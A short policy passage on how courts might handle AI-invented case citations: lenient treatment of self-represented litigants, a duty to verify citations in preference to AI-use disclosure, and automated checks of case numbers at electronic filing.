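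Litigants without lawyers need different treatment because the bar association can't discipline them and many won't know that a chatbot can invent a precedent. A fine for a first mistake would be harsh, though the court should still disregard the citation.

Requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI would help judges less than requiring them to verify every citation. If most lawyers come to use AI, most filings will carry the same notice, and judges won't be able to tell from it which citations are false. A careless lawyer can also leave the notice out. A duty to verify would apply whether a chatbot or a person made the mistake, so the court wouldn't have to prove that anyone had used AI. Requiring a copy of each cited judgment, or a link to it, would make the duty easy to enforce and save judges from having to search for the judgments.

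The courts could also run the case-number checker when someone files a brief electronically. Case numbers follow a fixed pattern, so ordinary software could extract them and warn the filer about any that don't exist. Filers could correct typing errors before a judge saw the brief, and the NCA could count the warnings and how many filers ignored them.
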